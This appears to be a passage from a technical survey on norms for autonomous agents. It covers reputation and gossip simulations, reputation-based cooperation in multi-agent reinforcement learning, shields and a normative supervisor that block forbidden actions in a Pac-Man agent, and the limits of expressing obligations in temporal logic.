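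| Task and model | Direct answer | Program | Program, after examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Tax: GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Tax: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage: o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Baggage: GPT-5.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Baggage: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

Examples helped a lot with baggage fees but made o3 much worse at taxes. No model or method was best throughout. The tax results come from only 35 cases, so although o3 scored 44.4%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 60%. Dou and colleagues also chose these cases for their difficulty, and newer models have since appeared, so the scores don't measure what language models can do in general.

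A large share of the errors were wrong answers, including some from programs that ran without crashing. This is worrying for anyone who wants a language model to translate a traffic code into formal rules, because a wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash. The tests also supply the rules in writing, so a good score wouldn't show that a model knows the unwritten ones.

### How serious is a learned norm?

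Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and a self-driving taxi can avoid her only by braking hard. The taxi has learned from human drivers to brake smoothly and not to hit people. It also needs to rank the second norm far above the first, and critics can object that the data don't contain this ranking. Compliance rates are a poor guide to a norm's importance. Perhaps nearly all drivers wave to thank someone who lets them in, while many speed past schools, but speeding past a school is much worse than failing to wave.

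Other measures have the same problem. A classifier may assign the same 95% probability of being unacceptable to an insult and a murder. Inverse reinforcement learning showed only that the penalty for cutting in was above 3.8, so it could be 4 or 4,000. The problem also arose with Alcaraz's accident data. A second version of ARIA, which also uses support between arguments, produced a graph with the same 98.4% accuracy as the first, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either graph. Yet in the first graph, a difference in the number of children could override the fact that the people spared had crossed legally, while in the second, nothing could override it.

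An agent that treats every norm as absolute can ignore severity only until two norms conflict, as they do when the pedestrian steps out.

It is more promising to observe people when more is at stake. Suppose drivers in a great hurry lose 5 points for each step they wait instead of 1. Waiting two steps then has a return of

$$-5 + 0.9 \times (-5) + 0.81 \times 10 = -1.4$$

If these drivers cut in, then $10 - p > -1.4$, so the penalty must be below 11.4 and, given the earlier result, above 3.8. The calculation assumes that hurried drivers take the norm as seriously as everyone else, though they may be in a hurry because they are reckless. It also gives no upper limit for the most serious norms, because hardly anyone deliberately runs over a pedestrian to save time, however late they are.

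Sanctions are more direct evidence of how serious a norm is. Mahmoud and colleagues report a distinction between folkways, such as table manners, which people enforce mildly, and mores, such as the ban on incest, which they enforce strictly. A program that observes frowns in one case and prison sentences in the other can safely infer which norm is more serious. Finer comparisons are unreliable, because a sanction also depends on how easily offenders escape. In the previous section's example, a city that punished one speeding taxi in five needed a fine above €125 to deter speeding. If it punished every speeding taxi, a fine above €25 would be enough, although the offence would be just as serious.

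People can also tell the program which of two violations is worse. This is slow, but it measures severity directly. Using a language model instead would be cheaper, but its judgements may depend on phrasing. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how words that express obligation influence models' judgements about what is obligatory, and reports that reasoning in the prompt is an effective remedy. The scores from Ozeki and colleagues and from Dou and colleagues don't show how well models would do this task, since neither group asked models to compare the severity of two violations.

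The objection therefore holds for programs that only watch what people do, and it is strongest for the most important norms. Many of those norms are already written down as laws, so a designer can rank them by hand above anything the taxi learns from data, such as how smoothly to brake.

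## Reputation as a way to enforce norms

Social reputation is what other agents believe and pass on about an agent's conduct. It can enforce unwritten norms that have no formal sanctions. For example, nobody fines a taxi for braking roughly, but passengers can warn one another, and the taxi may lose customers as a result.

Suppose Mia is choosing a taxi. If she has ridden in taxi 12 and it braked hard, she has direct experience of an unpleasant ride. If she has only heard that it brakes hard, she knows its reputation, and somebody else had the unpleasant ride. Trust is her willingness to rely on the taxi, and it depends only partly on reputation. She may trust a taxi with a poor reputation if her own rides in it were smooth. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, note that designers of electronic marketplaces often treat trust and reputation as the same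 thing.

The taxi's computer may also record when the taxi brakes hard, but this record affects passengers' choices only if they find out about it. The "reputation" in HAVA is a record of this kind, not a social reputation, and it scales the agent's own reward.

### Image and reputation

Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci distinguish an agent's image from its reputation. An image is an evaluator's own belief about how well a target meets some norm or standard. Reputation is what people say about the target. Mia can know that taxi 12 has a bad reputation without believing that it drives badly, and she can pass the reputation on whether or not she believes it. In *Reputation*, they therefore treat reputation as both a property of an agent and the process of passing on beliefs about that property.

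Their account has four roles. Besides evaluators and targets, there are beneficiaries, whose interests the evaluation concerns, and gossipers, who spread the evaluation. One agent can have several roles, but different agents can also have different roles. When parents judge the quality of children's television, the parents are the evaluators, the broadcasters are the targets and the children are the beneficiaries.

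The distinction matters because a person who says "I think taxi 12 is dangerous" is responsible for the claim, and the taxi's owner can retaliate, whereas a person who says "People say taxi 12 is dangerous" takes less responsibility. Giardini and colleagues describe a simulated industrial district, SOCRATE, in which firms exchanged evaluations of suppliers. With the same percentage of cheating, product quality was higher when firms could pass on evaluations without naming a source than when every evaluation had a named source. But anonymity also protects liars from punishment, because nobody can identify them.

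Online rating systems usually lack this kind of exchange. Buyers on eBay report to the platform, which computes a score, and they tend to rate sellers positively. Giardini and colleagues argue that this courtesy weakens the deterrent, because a seller with a good score can sell some poor goods before the score falls.

### Agents competing for food

*Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) uses a simulation to test whether reputation helps agents that follow a norm. Agents move around a grid looking for food, which gives them energy. Eating takes time, and a neighbour can attack an agent while it eats. *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002) rebuilds the simulation with 50 agents and 25 pieces of food on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. In this version, a piece of food provides 20 units of energy, a move uses 1, and an attack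 drains 4 from both the attacker and the victim. The attacker takes the food if it has more energy than the victim.

The norm is "finders keepers". Each piece of food belongs to whoever is nearest when it appears, and nobody may attack an agent that is eating its own food. An agent that finds no free food nearby follows one of these strategies:

- A blind agent attacks any neighbour that is eating.
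- A strategic agent attacks only neighbours that are weaker than itself.
- A normative agent also attacks only weaker neighbours, but leaves them alone if they own the food.

The simulation measures strength (the agents' average energy at the end), inequality (the standard deviation of energy between agents) and aggression (the number of attacks). Hales calls strength a total, but the figures make sense only as averages. When all agents follow the same strategy, the results are:

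| Strategy | Strength | Inequality | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4287 | 1443 | 9235 |
| Strategic | 4727 | 1775 | 4634 |
| Normative | 5585 | 604 | 3018 |

A population of norm-followers is the strongest, most equal and least aggressive. Strategic agents fight about half as often as blind ones but end up less equal, because strong agents are safe from attack and keep getting stronger.

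The norm works much less well when half the agents ignore it. Strategic agents are then cheaters, because they take food from its owners while the norm-followers respect the cheaters' property. To reduce this disadvantage, norm-followers in the 1998 simulation remembered which agents had attacked them while they were eating their own food, and stopped respecting those agents' property. In another version, norm-followers also shared their lists of cheaters with neighbours that were not on the list. The first pair of rows below comes from an earlier experiment by Conte and Castelfranchi.

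| What norm-followers know | Group | Strength | Inequality | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheaters | cheaters | 5897 | 1219 | 3168 |
| | norm-followers | 2634 | 651 | 2034 |
| Own experience | cheaters | 5973 | 1314 | 3142 |
| | norm-followers | 3764 | 631 | 1284 |
| Own experience and gossip | cheaters | 4968 | 2130 | 2417 |
| | norm-followers | 4734 | 737 | 2031 |

### Who bears the cost of compliance

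Without any knowledge of cheaters, norm-followers end up 3,263 units behind. Private memory reduces the gap to 2,209, and gossip reduces it to 234.

Private memory makes the norm-followers stronger, but the cheaters also get slightly stronger. Adding gossip raises the norm-followers' strength by 970 and lowers the cheaters' by 1,005. The average over both groups hardly changes, so gossip moves about 1,000 units per agent from cheaters to norm-followers. In this sense, sharing reputations shifts the burden of compliance onto violators.

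The shift happens because gossip lets norm-followers identify the cheaters after fewer attacks. Without gossip, if there are 25 cheaters and 25 norm-followers, each cheater has to attack each norm-follower before all the norm-followers know all the cheaters, which takes 25 × 25 = 625 attacks. If the norm-followers share what they know, 25 attacks can be enough, one by each cheater. After that, the norm no longer protects the cheaters' own food.

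The cheaters still ended up slightly stronger on average, but strength varied by about 300 between runs, so the norm-followers were probably stronger in some of them. Castelfranchi and colleagues conclude that gossip may help make compliance competitive, which fits these figures. However, the agents never change their strategies, so the simulation doesn't show that a bad reputation would persuade a cheater to comply.

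In Hales's version, where agents act one at a time instead of simultaneously, the gap was 2,459 with private memory and 437 with gossip. The order in which agents act therefore changes the exact figures but not the main finding.

### When accusations are wrong

No agent lies in these simulations, and a cheater can never lose its bad reputation. Giardini and colleagues report that the advantage of gossip disappears once cheaters bluff and errors in their favour spread.

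Innocent agents can also be accused. Hales tested this by attaching reputations to groups, so that a single attack on the owner of a piece of food gave the attacker's entire group a bad reputation. Agents gossip in all the results below.

| Who has a reputation | Cheaters' strength | Norm-followers' strength |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 4317 | 3880 |
| Ten groups, each all cheaters or all norm-followers | 3906 | 4370 |
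| Two groups, one of cheaters and one of norm-followers | 3730 | 4559 |
| The same two groups after swapping one agent | 4146 | 3993 |

When the groups match the agents' behaviour, stereotyping puts the norm-followers ahead, because one attack identifies every cheater in a group. Swapping one agent from each group reverses the result, because the cheater now among the norm-followers gives them all a bad reputation and they stop respecting one another's property. Making bad reputations permanent worsens this, so a real system would need some way for agents to regain a good reputation.

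### Refusing to help the badly behaved

Research on indirect reciprocity studies reputation as a reason to cooperate. An agent may never again meet someone it helps, but observers give the helper a good standing, and others then help it. The usual model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. Researchers in this field call the rule by which observers assign standings a "social norm". "Assessment rule" is clearer here because the rule defines what counts as good conduct, much as a constitutive norm does.

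Suppose a driver loses 1 point by letting another car merge, and the other driver gains 3. Car 7 decides whether to let car 4 in, and will need to merge itself later. Other drivers will let car 7 in only if it has good standing. The table shows car 7's standing under three assessment rules and, in brackets, its total payoff from both encounters.

| Car 4's standing | Car 7's choice | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring |
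|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | lets it in | good (2) | good (2) | good (2) |
| good | refuses | bad (0) | bad (0) | bad (0) |
| bad | lets it in | bad (−1) | good (2) | good (2) |
| bad | refuses | good (3) | good (3) | bad (0) |

All three rules give car 7 a reason to help a car in good standing. They differ when car 4 is in bad standing, perhaps because it refused to let in a driver in good standing. Under stern judging, car 7 loses no points by refusing car 4 and keeps its own good standing. If car 7 lets car 4 in, it loses 1 point now and misses a benefit of 3 points later. Car 4 can recover its standing by letting in a driver in good standing.

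Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on whether it helped. Car 7 would lose its good standing by refusing car 4, so it does better to let car 4 in, and car 4 goes unpunished for its earlier refusal. An assessment rule can therefore enforce a norm of helping only if it treats justified refusals differently from unjustified ones.

Standings also depend on somebody reporting what happened. If a report reaches the other drivers with probability $q$, and car 7 otherwise keeps its good standing, its expected payoff from refusing a car of good standing is $3(1-q)$. Its payoff from letting the car in is 2, so helping is better only if $q$ is above one third. But reporting takes effort and benefits mostly other people. Santos, Pacheco and Santos, in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, subtracted an amount from the recipient's payoff for each report. Cooperation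 survived only under stern judging and simple standing, and only if that amount was small and donors could predict fairly well whether a recipient would report them.

In their model, individual agents can misjudge a standing, but there is one public record. Without a shared record, disagreements can spread. Suppose one observer thinks car 4 is good and another thinks it is bad. Under stern judging, whether or not car 7 lets car 4 in, one observer will approve and the other will disapprove, so they will disagree about car 7 as well. Simple standing is more robust here, because both observers approve if car 7 lets car 4 in.

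Learning agents can discover reputation-based cooperation. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) paired 500 Q-learning agents at random and assigned their reputations centrally. The agents learned to cooperate under the stern judging and simple standing rules, while image scoring and the other rules tested led to general defection. Cooperation spread only after enough agents had begun to treat others according to their reputations, and stern judging needed fewer such agents.

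### Learning to rate others: LR2

In all these models, somebody chooses the assessment rule in advance. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) let the agents learn it. Their method is called LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward). They placed 400 agents on a square grid, where each played repeatedly with its four neighbours. The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators receive 1 point each and two defectors receive 0. If only one defects, the defector receives $T$, which is more than 1, and the cooperator receives $S$, which is negative.

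Each agent learns one policy for playing and another for rating its neighbours. Its reputation $\rho$ is a running average of the ratings it receives, between 0 and 1. During training, this reputation changes the reward $r$ that it earns from the game:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \bigl(\beta + (1-\beta)\rho\bigr)\, r$$

If $\beta = 0.6$, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps 60% of its reward, and an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps all of it. When $T = 1.3$ and all four neighbours cooperate, a defector with a reputation of 0 earns 5.2 points but keeps only 3.12. A cooperator with a reputation of 1 earns 4 points and keeps them all, so cooperating is now better.

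Each agent trains its rating policy to influence how its neighbours behave. After the neighbours adjust their play, the agent compares what it earned from each one with its average over all four. As printed, the formula adds up these differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses them separately. The agent also incurs a penalty, weighted by $\mu$, for rating a neighbour differently than that neighbour's other neighbours do.

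Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that saw only past actions, and with agents that saw reputations but kept their full rewards. The table shows the share of cooperative choices after training. An agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner in the snowdrift game, and the same as its partner in the stag hunt.

| Game | $T$, $S$ | No reputation | Reputation as information | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
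| Mild prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Harder prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Seeing reputations was almost enough by itself in three of these games. Changing the rewards made a large difference only in the harder prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation there is also fragile. With $T = 1.3$ and $S = -0.33$, the cooperation rate was 0.82, but it fell to 0.01 when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. It fell to 0.35 when 10% of the agents counted only game rewards and ignored their reputations, and to zero when 30% did. This is a serious limitation for open systems, where designers can't control how other people's agents weigh reputation.

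Cooperation was highest with a small penalty for private disagreement ($\mu = 0.2$). Agents cooperated less when there was no penalty or when it was too large, and at $T = 1.37$ they cooperated least under the strongest penalty.

Ren and colleagues say that LR2 consistently beats fixed assessment rules, but their figures don't fully support this. At $T = 1.37$ and $\beta = 0.6$, LR2 reached only 0.15, compared with 0.37 for simple standing. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raised LR2 to 0.92, though the fixed rules might have improved too. Stern judging produced no cooperation on this grid, unlike among Chiva Gil's randomly paired agents. The best assessment rule therefore seems to depend on who meets whom and how the agents learn.

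Another problem with the reward formula is that multiplying by reputation also enlarges losses, as *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. With $S = -0.3$, an agent that cooperates while all four neighbours defect loses 1.2 points if it has a perfect reputation but only 0.72 if it has the worst one. An agent with a good reputation therefore loses more by being the first to cooperate.

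### Learning from game rewards alone: COOPER

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, leaves the rewards unchanged. Each agent keeps a score from −1 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. Before a game, a gossip module combines these scores with the scores kept by the agent's neighbours in a social network. The agent uses the result to choose an action. After the game, an interaction module updates the agent's score for its partner. The agent learns all three steps from its rewards in the games.

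In one test, a single COOPER agent joined a group whose members refused to cooperate with anyone whose score was 0.5 or lower. It learned to cooperate often enough to pass this threshold. When it was central in the network, its high ratings of the others also led them to cooperate with one another. The agent had no built-in concern for its reputation, so the test is fairly direct evidence that reputation can make compliance worthwhile.

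In other tests, all the agents learned from scratch. Ten COOPER agents played the donation game, with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, on a network with a few highly connected members. They cooperated 72.6% of the time, more than LR2 agents or agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a reputation module. COOPER also did moderately better than both in the coin game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but takes 2 points from that player.

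Cooperation fell to 39.8% with 30 agents and 33.6% with 60, perhaps because gossip takes longer to reach everyone. It fell to 47% among ten agents that could manipulate the scores they shared. Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation, and removing the interaction module prevented it, because the gossip was then unrelated to what the agents had done. Song and colleagues suggest that agents could track how well each neighbour's gossip matches later experience, but they have not tested this.

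The agents learned an odd assessment rule. In a fully connected network, an agent's score falls by about 1 when the agent receives help and rises by about 1 when its partner refuses to help. Agents help partners with scores above −0.3 and refuse those below −0.6. Two agents that start at 0 therefore help each other in one round, refuse each other in the next, and then start again. Each earns 0.2 in the first round and 0 in the second, which is half of what each would earn if both always helped.

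Song and colleagues argue that nobody can gain by departing from this pattern, but they check only a single refusal. Suppose agent A follows the rule and agent B always refuses. A helps in the first round, which lowers B's score to −1. A then refuses, which brings B's score back to 0, so A helps again. B's earnings are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
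| B always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

This calculation uses Song and colleagues' two-agent summary, which leaves out gossip, so the trained agents may be harder to exploit. In the summary, though, a refusal never lowers B's own score. The rule in effect tracks whose turn it is to receive help, and B can keep receiving help without ever giving any.

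## Blocking forbidden actions in a learning agent

A bad reputation can only follow a violation, but a designer who controls an agent can place a filter between the agent and its environment to remove forbidden actions before the agent takes them. This is a form of regimentation. One kind of filter is a shield, which designers compute from a temporal-logic formula before the agent starts work. Another is a normative supervisor, which reasons about the norms again at each step.

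### Shields

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes paths, which are infinite sequences of states. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- $Xp$: $p$ holds in the next state.
- $Fp$: $p$ holds now or in some later state.
- $Gp$: $p$ holds now and in every later state.
- $p\,U\,q$: $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds until then.

The formula $G\neg\mathit{collision}$ means that the car never collides. In Neufeld and colleagues' description of how to build a shield for this formula, a designer models the road as a simplified Markov decision process that includes the likely behaviour of other vehicles. A program then computes the probability of violating the formula for each state and action, and the shield blocks actions for which this probability is too high.

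Here is an example with invented numbers for the car at the junction:

| Action | Estimated return | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 10 | 0.20 |
| Creep forward | 7 | 0.02 |
| Wait | 6.2 | 0.001 |

If the designer allows a probability of at most 0.01, the car has to wait. If the limit is 0.05, the car may also creep forward. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the allowed actions, so the agent creeps forward because that has the higher return. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It would replace "cut in" with one of the two safe actions, not necessarily the one with the higher return.

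The probabilities come from the simplified model. If vans in that model always keep to the speed limit, the shield will underestimate the danger from a speeding van.

### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter that works from norms instead of a temporal formula. They tested it on an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man by Q-learning. The agent gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts.

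Before each move, the supervisor goes through these steps:

1. It receives the current state and the possible moves, such as north, east and stop.
2. It translates the state into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whether a ghost is scared.
3. It adds the norms as defeasible rules. Constitutive norms specify which moves count as eating a ghost.
4. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which moves are obligatory or forbidden.
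5. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest estimated return.

Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3) and a scared ghost is directly north of it, at (2,4). Pac-Man can't know where the ghost will go next, so the rules forbid any move that ends within one cell of the ghost's current position. Moving north ends in the ghost's cell, and stopping leaves Pac-Man one cell away, so both are forbidden. Moving east, south or west leaves Pac-Man two cells away, so those moves remain available.

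If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, every move may be forbidden. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil" by giving each move a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{norms complied with} - \text{norms violated}$$

It passes the highest-scoring moves to the agent, which chooses among them by estimated return. It also saves a report of the situation, which designers can use to revise the norms.

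The score gives every norm the same weight, which is a serious weakness outside Pac-Man. Suppose one action complies with two minor traffic rules but breaks the rule against endangering pedestrians, and another only breaks a rule against honking. The first scores $2-1=1$ and the second $0-1=-1$, so the supervisor would choose the action that endangers a pedestrian.

### What happened in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues used two trained policies. The "safe" policy avoided all ghosts, while the "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ones. The table gives the results for 100 games per test.

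| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, eat no ghosts | 89% | 1193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, eat no ghosts | 92% | 1212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger | 87% | 1336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

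The supervisor worked on the hungry policy, reducing the ghosts eaten from 1.7 per game to none. The lower score is unavoidable, because ghosts are worth up to 800 points per game. The differences in games won are small enough to be chance, so the test provides no evidence that the supervisor made the agent worse at winning.

The supervisor is less reliable than the row of zeros suggests. In the longer test by Hatschka and colleagues, an agent with this kind of supervisor still occasionally ate ghosts.

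The last row shows the results with revised norms. The violation reports had identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might have no way to comply. For example, Pac-Man and the blue ghost may reach a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost isn't scared when Pac-Man chooses its move, so no rule blocks the move, but Pac-Man ends up eating the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering these places and report that this eliminated violations. However, the agent had eaten only one blue ghost in 100 games without the extra norm, so the improvement could easily be luck.

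A more definite advantage is that designers can change the norms without retraining the agent. All four tests used the same hungry policy. But the theorem prover has to run before every move.

### Why no temporal operator can mean "obligatory"

Shields avoid running a theorem prover during operation, so it would be useful to translate norms into LTL and build shields from them. In a later paper, Neufeld and colleagues asked whether this is possible.

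The duties considered here apply at every moment. A state violates $O(p \mid q)$ if $q$ is true in it and $p$ is false, and a path complies if none of its states violates the duty. The most ambitious translation into LTL would be an operator $\mathbf{O}(p,q)$ meaning "$p$ is obligatory when $q$ holds". It would be true on exactly the paths that comply, and its negation would be true on exactly the paths that comply with the negated norm.

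No such operator exists if at least one path complies with at least one obligation:

1. Take a path $\sigma$ that complies with $O(p \mid q)$, such as a journey on which the car stops at every red light.
2. Since truth equals compliance, $\mathbf{O}(p,q)$ is true on $\sigma$.
3. The negation, $\neg\mathbf{O}(p,q)$, means that $p$ is not obligatory when $q$ holds. This is a permission.
4. Nobody can violate a permission, so $\sigma$ complies with it too.
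5. Since truth equals compliance, $\neg\mathbf{O}(p,q)$ is also true on $\sigma$.
6. A formula and its negation are now both true on $\sigma$, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses no temporal operators, so it works in any logic where a formula and its negation can't both be true. The problem comes from requiring a statement of duty to be true exactly when the duty is complied with. A driver who runs a red light still had a duty to stop, but under the proposed translation, running the light would make it false that she had that duty.

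### Describing the paths that comply

A shield doesn't need a formula that means "obligatory". It only needs one that separates the paths that comply from those that don't, which Neufeld and colleagues call a compliance specification. For a single obligation $O(p \mid q)$, this is

$$G(q \rightarrow p)$$

or "always, if $q$ then $p$". The contradiction disappears because the negation no longer expresses a permission. The negation of "always, if the light is red, the car is stopped" is "at some point the light is red and the car isn't stopped", which describes a violation.

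Such formulas are hard to write by hand when norms have exceptions and priorities, so Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that generates them. For every possible set of labels, it gives the labels to the theorem prover as facts and checks which obligations follow. A set is "bad" if it makes something obligatory that the prover can't show to be the case. The final formula requires the agent to avoid every state with a bad set of labels.

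Take the labels *red*, *wave* and *stopped*, the rule that cars must stop at red, and a stronger rule that permits a driver to go on when an officer waves. There are eight sets of labels. Only the set with *red* alone is bad, because either of the other labels removes the violation. The resulting formula should be

$$G\neg(\mathit{red} \wedge \neg\mathit{wave} \wedge \neg\mathit{stopped})$$

which is equivalent to "always, if the light is red and no officer waves, the car is stopped". The algorithm has thus turned the priority into an exception, as a careful designer would.

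The published formula, however, lists only the labels present in a bad set. Here it would be $G\neg\mathit{red}$, which forbids the car from ever being at a red light, even if it stops. The formula must also list the absent labels for the method to handle exceptions correctly.

The other difficulty is the number of sets, which doubles with each label:

| Labels | Sets to test | Time at 0.01 seconds per set |
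|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | almost 3 hours |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 4 months |

The time per set is invented. A designer only has to run the algorithm once, before training, so three hours may be acceptable. A traffic code with hundreds of labels takes too long to process unless the program can skip irrelevant or impossible combinations.

### Norms about actions

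In the example, *stopped* is a fact about a state, but many norms are about actions, which the labels in a labelled Markov decision process don't record. If stopping is an action, every red light without an officer looks like a violation, whatever the car does next. A ban on drinking while driving produces the opposite error, because a state labelled *driving* looks harmless even if the driver drinks in it.

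Neufeld and colleagues therefore added an algorithm that tests each set of labels with each action. If an action fulfils the duties in a state on the bad list, the algorithm removes the state from the list and makes the action compulsory there. If an action breaks a norm in a state that seemed harmless, the algorithm forbids that action there.

An LTL formula can't name an action directly, so it describes the action by the labels of the states before and after it. Braking might become "moving now, stopped in the next state", which also describes a car hitting a wall. A crash would therefore satisfy a formula that requires braking, and a formula that forbids braking would also forbid anything else that stops the car.

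The published algorithm has another flaw when several actions fulfil the same duty. Suppose a car must leave a junction and can do so by going north or east. If the program tests north first, it makes going north compulsory, removes the state from the bad list, and never records that going east would also fulfil the duty.

### Fallback duties

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a deeper problem because an LTL formula can't rank one violation above another, as with the 10-metre rule. Neufeld and colleagues say an agent complies fully if it violates nothing, and weakly if it fulfils the fallback duty for every duty it violates. The table shows both standards applied to Forrester's gentle murder.

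| What happens | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No killing | yes | yes |
| A gentle killing | no | yes |
| A violent killing | no | no |

Adding the fallback duty provably makes no difference to full compliance, because the duty to kill gently never applies to an agent that never kills. For weak compliance, the primary duty usually makes no difference, so the agent may kill at any time, as long as it does so gently.

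Weak compliance suits a contract but not a moral rule, as did the single rule that let a customer pay an invoice late with interest. A designer could write one formula for each standard and try the stricter one first, but that ranking would be outside the formulas, and the system would also need a way to determine when to give up on the stricter one.

### The merchant in the forest

Neufeld and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small game. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market and earns rewards for cutting wood, mining ore, picking both up and delivering them. Bandits attack in certain areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape, which always fails in this version.

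They gave the merchant three sets of norms:

| Norms | Best route under the LTL formula | Route under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Don't collect wood if you already have some | takes one piece of wood | the same |
| Don't cut or collect wood if you already have some | cuts and takes one piece of wood | the same |
| Stay out of danger; if in danger, negotiate | can't leave home, or enters both dangerous areas | enters one dangerous area, negotiates and avoids the other |

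Under the first set of norms, the merchant still cut down trees whose wood it couldn't take, because cutting earned a small reward. This complied with the norm against deforestation, which covered only collecting wood, so the designer had to add a constitutive norm to protect the trees.

The second set shows the problem with describing actions by their effects. The formula describes cutting as "at a tree now, at wood in the next state". If wood were already lying in a cell next to a tree, a merchant carrying wood couldn't walk from the tree to that cell, because the move would fit the description of cutting. The map had no such cell, so the routes matched.

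The third set contains a fallback duty, since handing over goods counts as negotiating. Under full compliance, the merchant must never be in danger, but every route out of its home area leads through danger. Weak compliance only requires it to hand over its goods, so its most profitable route goes through both dangerous areas. Only the supervisor produced the intended behaviour.

This is good evidence about what the formulas allow, but it doesn't test shielding, because the shielding tool was still under development and Neufeld and colleagues therefore chose the best compliant routes by hand. They also used a single map without random events, so it is hard to say how well either method would work with moving bandits.

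### Constraining the whole policy

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a different logic, called "stit" (short for "sees to it that"), in which obligations concern what an agent brings about. In the paper's version, an agent ought to see to it that something holds if it holds whenever the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, so duties come from expected values instead of a list of rules.

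The content of a duty is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can include a minimum probability. For example,

$$P_{\geq 0.85}(\neg\mathit{hazard}\; U\; \mathit{goal})$$

means that with probability at least 0.85, the agent reaches the goal without entering a hazard on the way. Among the policies that satisfy the formula, the designer wants the one with the highest return.

The algorithm begins with a policy that satisfies the formula and revises it one state at a time. In each state, it computes the probability of success after each action, discards actions whose probability is below the threshold, and switches to the best remaining action if this raises the return. It stops when no single switch would raise the return.

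The result may be far from the best policy. In one test, a robot on a six-state map had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one with a value of 78.71. Random switches helped it avoid getting stuck at such suboptimal policies. In a harder test on the same map, the algorithm with its best setting found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs.

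Makarova and Abbas also claim to prove that every revision preserves the constraint, but the published test doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a taxi must reach a hospital with probability at least 0.4. Half its trips get stuck in traffic, and the rest reach a bridge. From there, its current route reaches the hospital 80% of the time, so the overall probability is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which is just enough. A more profitable route from the bridge reaches the hospital 40% of the time. It passes the test at the bridge because $0.4 \geq 0.4$, but it lowers the overall probability to 0.2. The algorithm would need to check the probability from the start of the journey before accepting a switch.

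With that correction, the approach has an advantage over the supervisor because it evaluates an action by everything that may follow. It is less useful as an account of norms because Makarova and Abbas set aside conflicts between norms. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

### Can a filter plan ahead?

The supervisor checks only whether the next action violates a norm. A taxi could therefore drive legally down a narrow one-way street whose only exit is a road closed to taxis. It would then have to break a norm, either by entering the closed road or by reversing. Neufeld and colleagues accept this criticism and attribute the problem to the complete separation of the agent's policy from the reasoning about norms.

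Extra norms can help, as with the dangerous places in the Pac-Man maze. But someone has to identify each dangerous place first, usually from a report that the agent has already been trapped there. Finding them this way is tolerable in a game, but much less so when the agent is driving on a road.

The objection applies less to shields, because their probabilities also cover later violations. A shield with an accurate model of the streets would block the turn into the one-way street.

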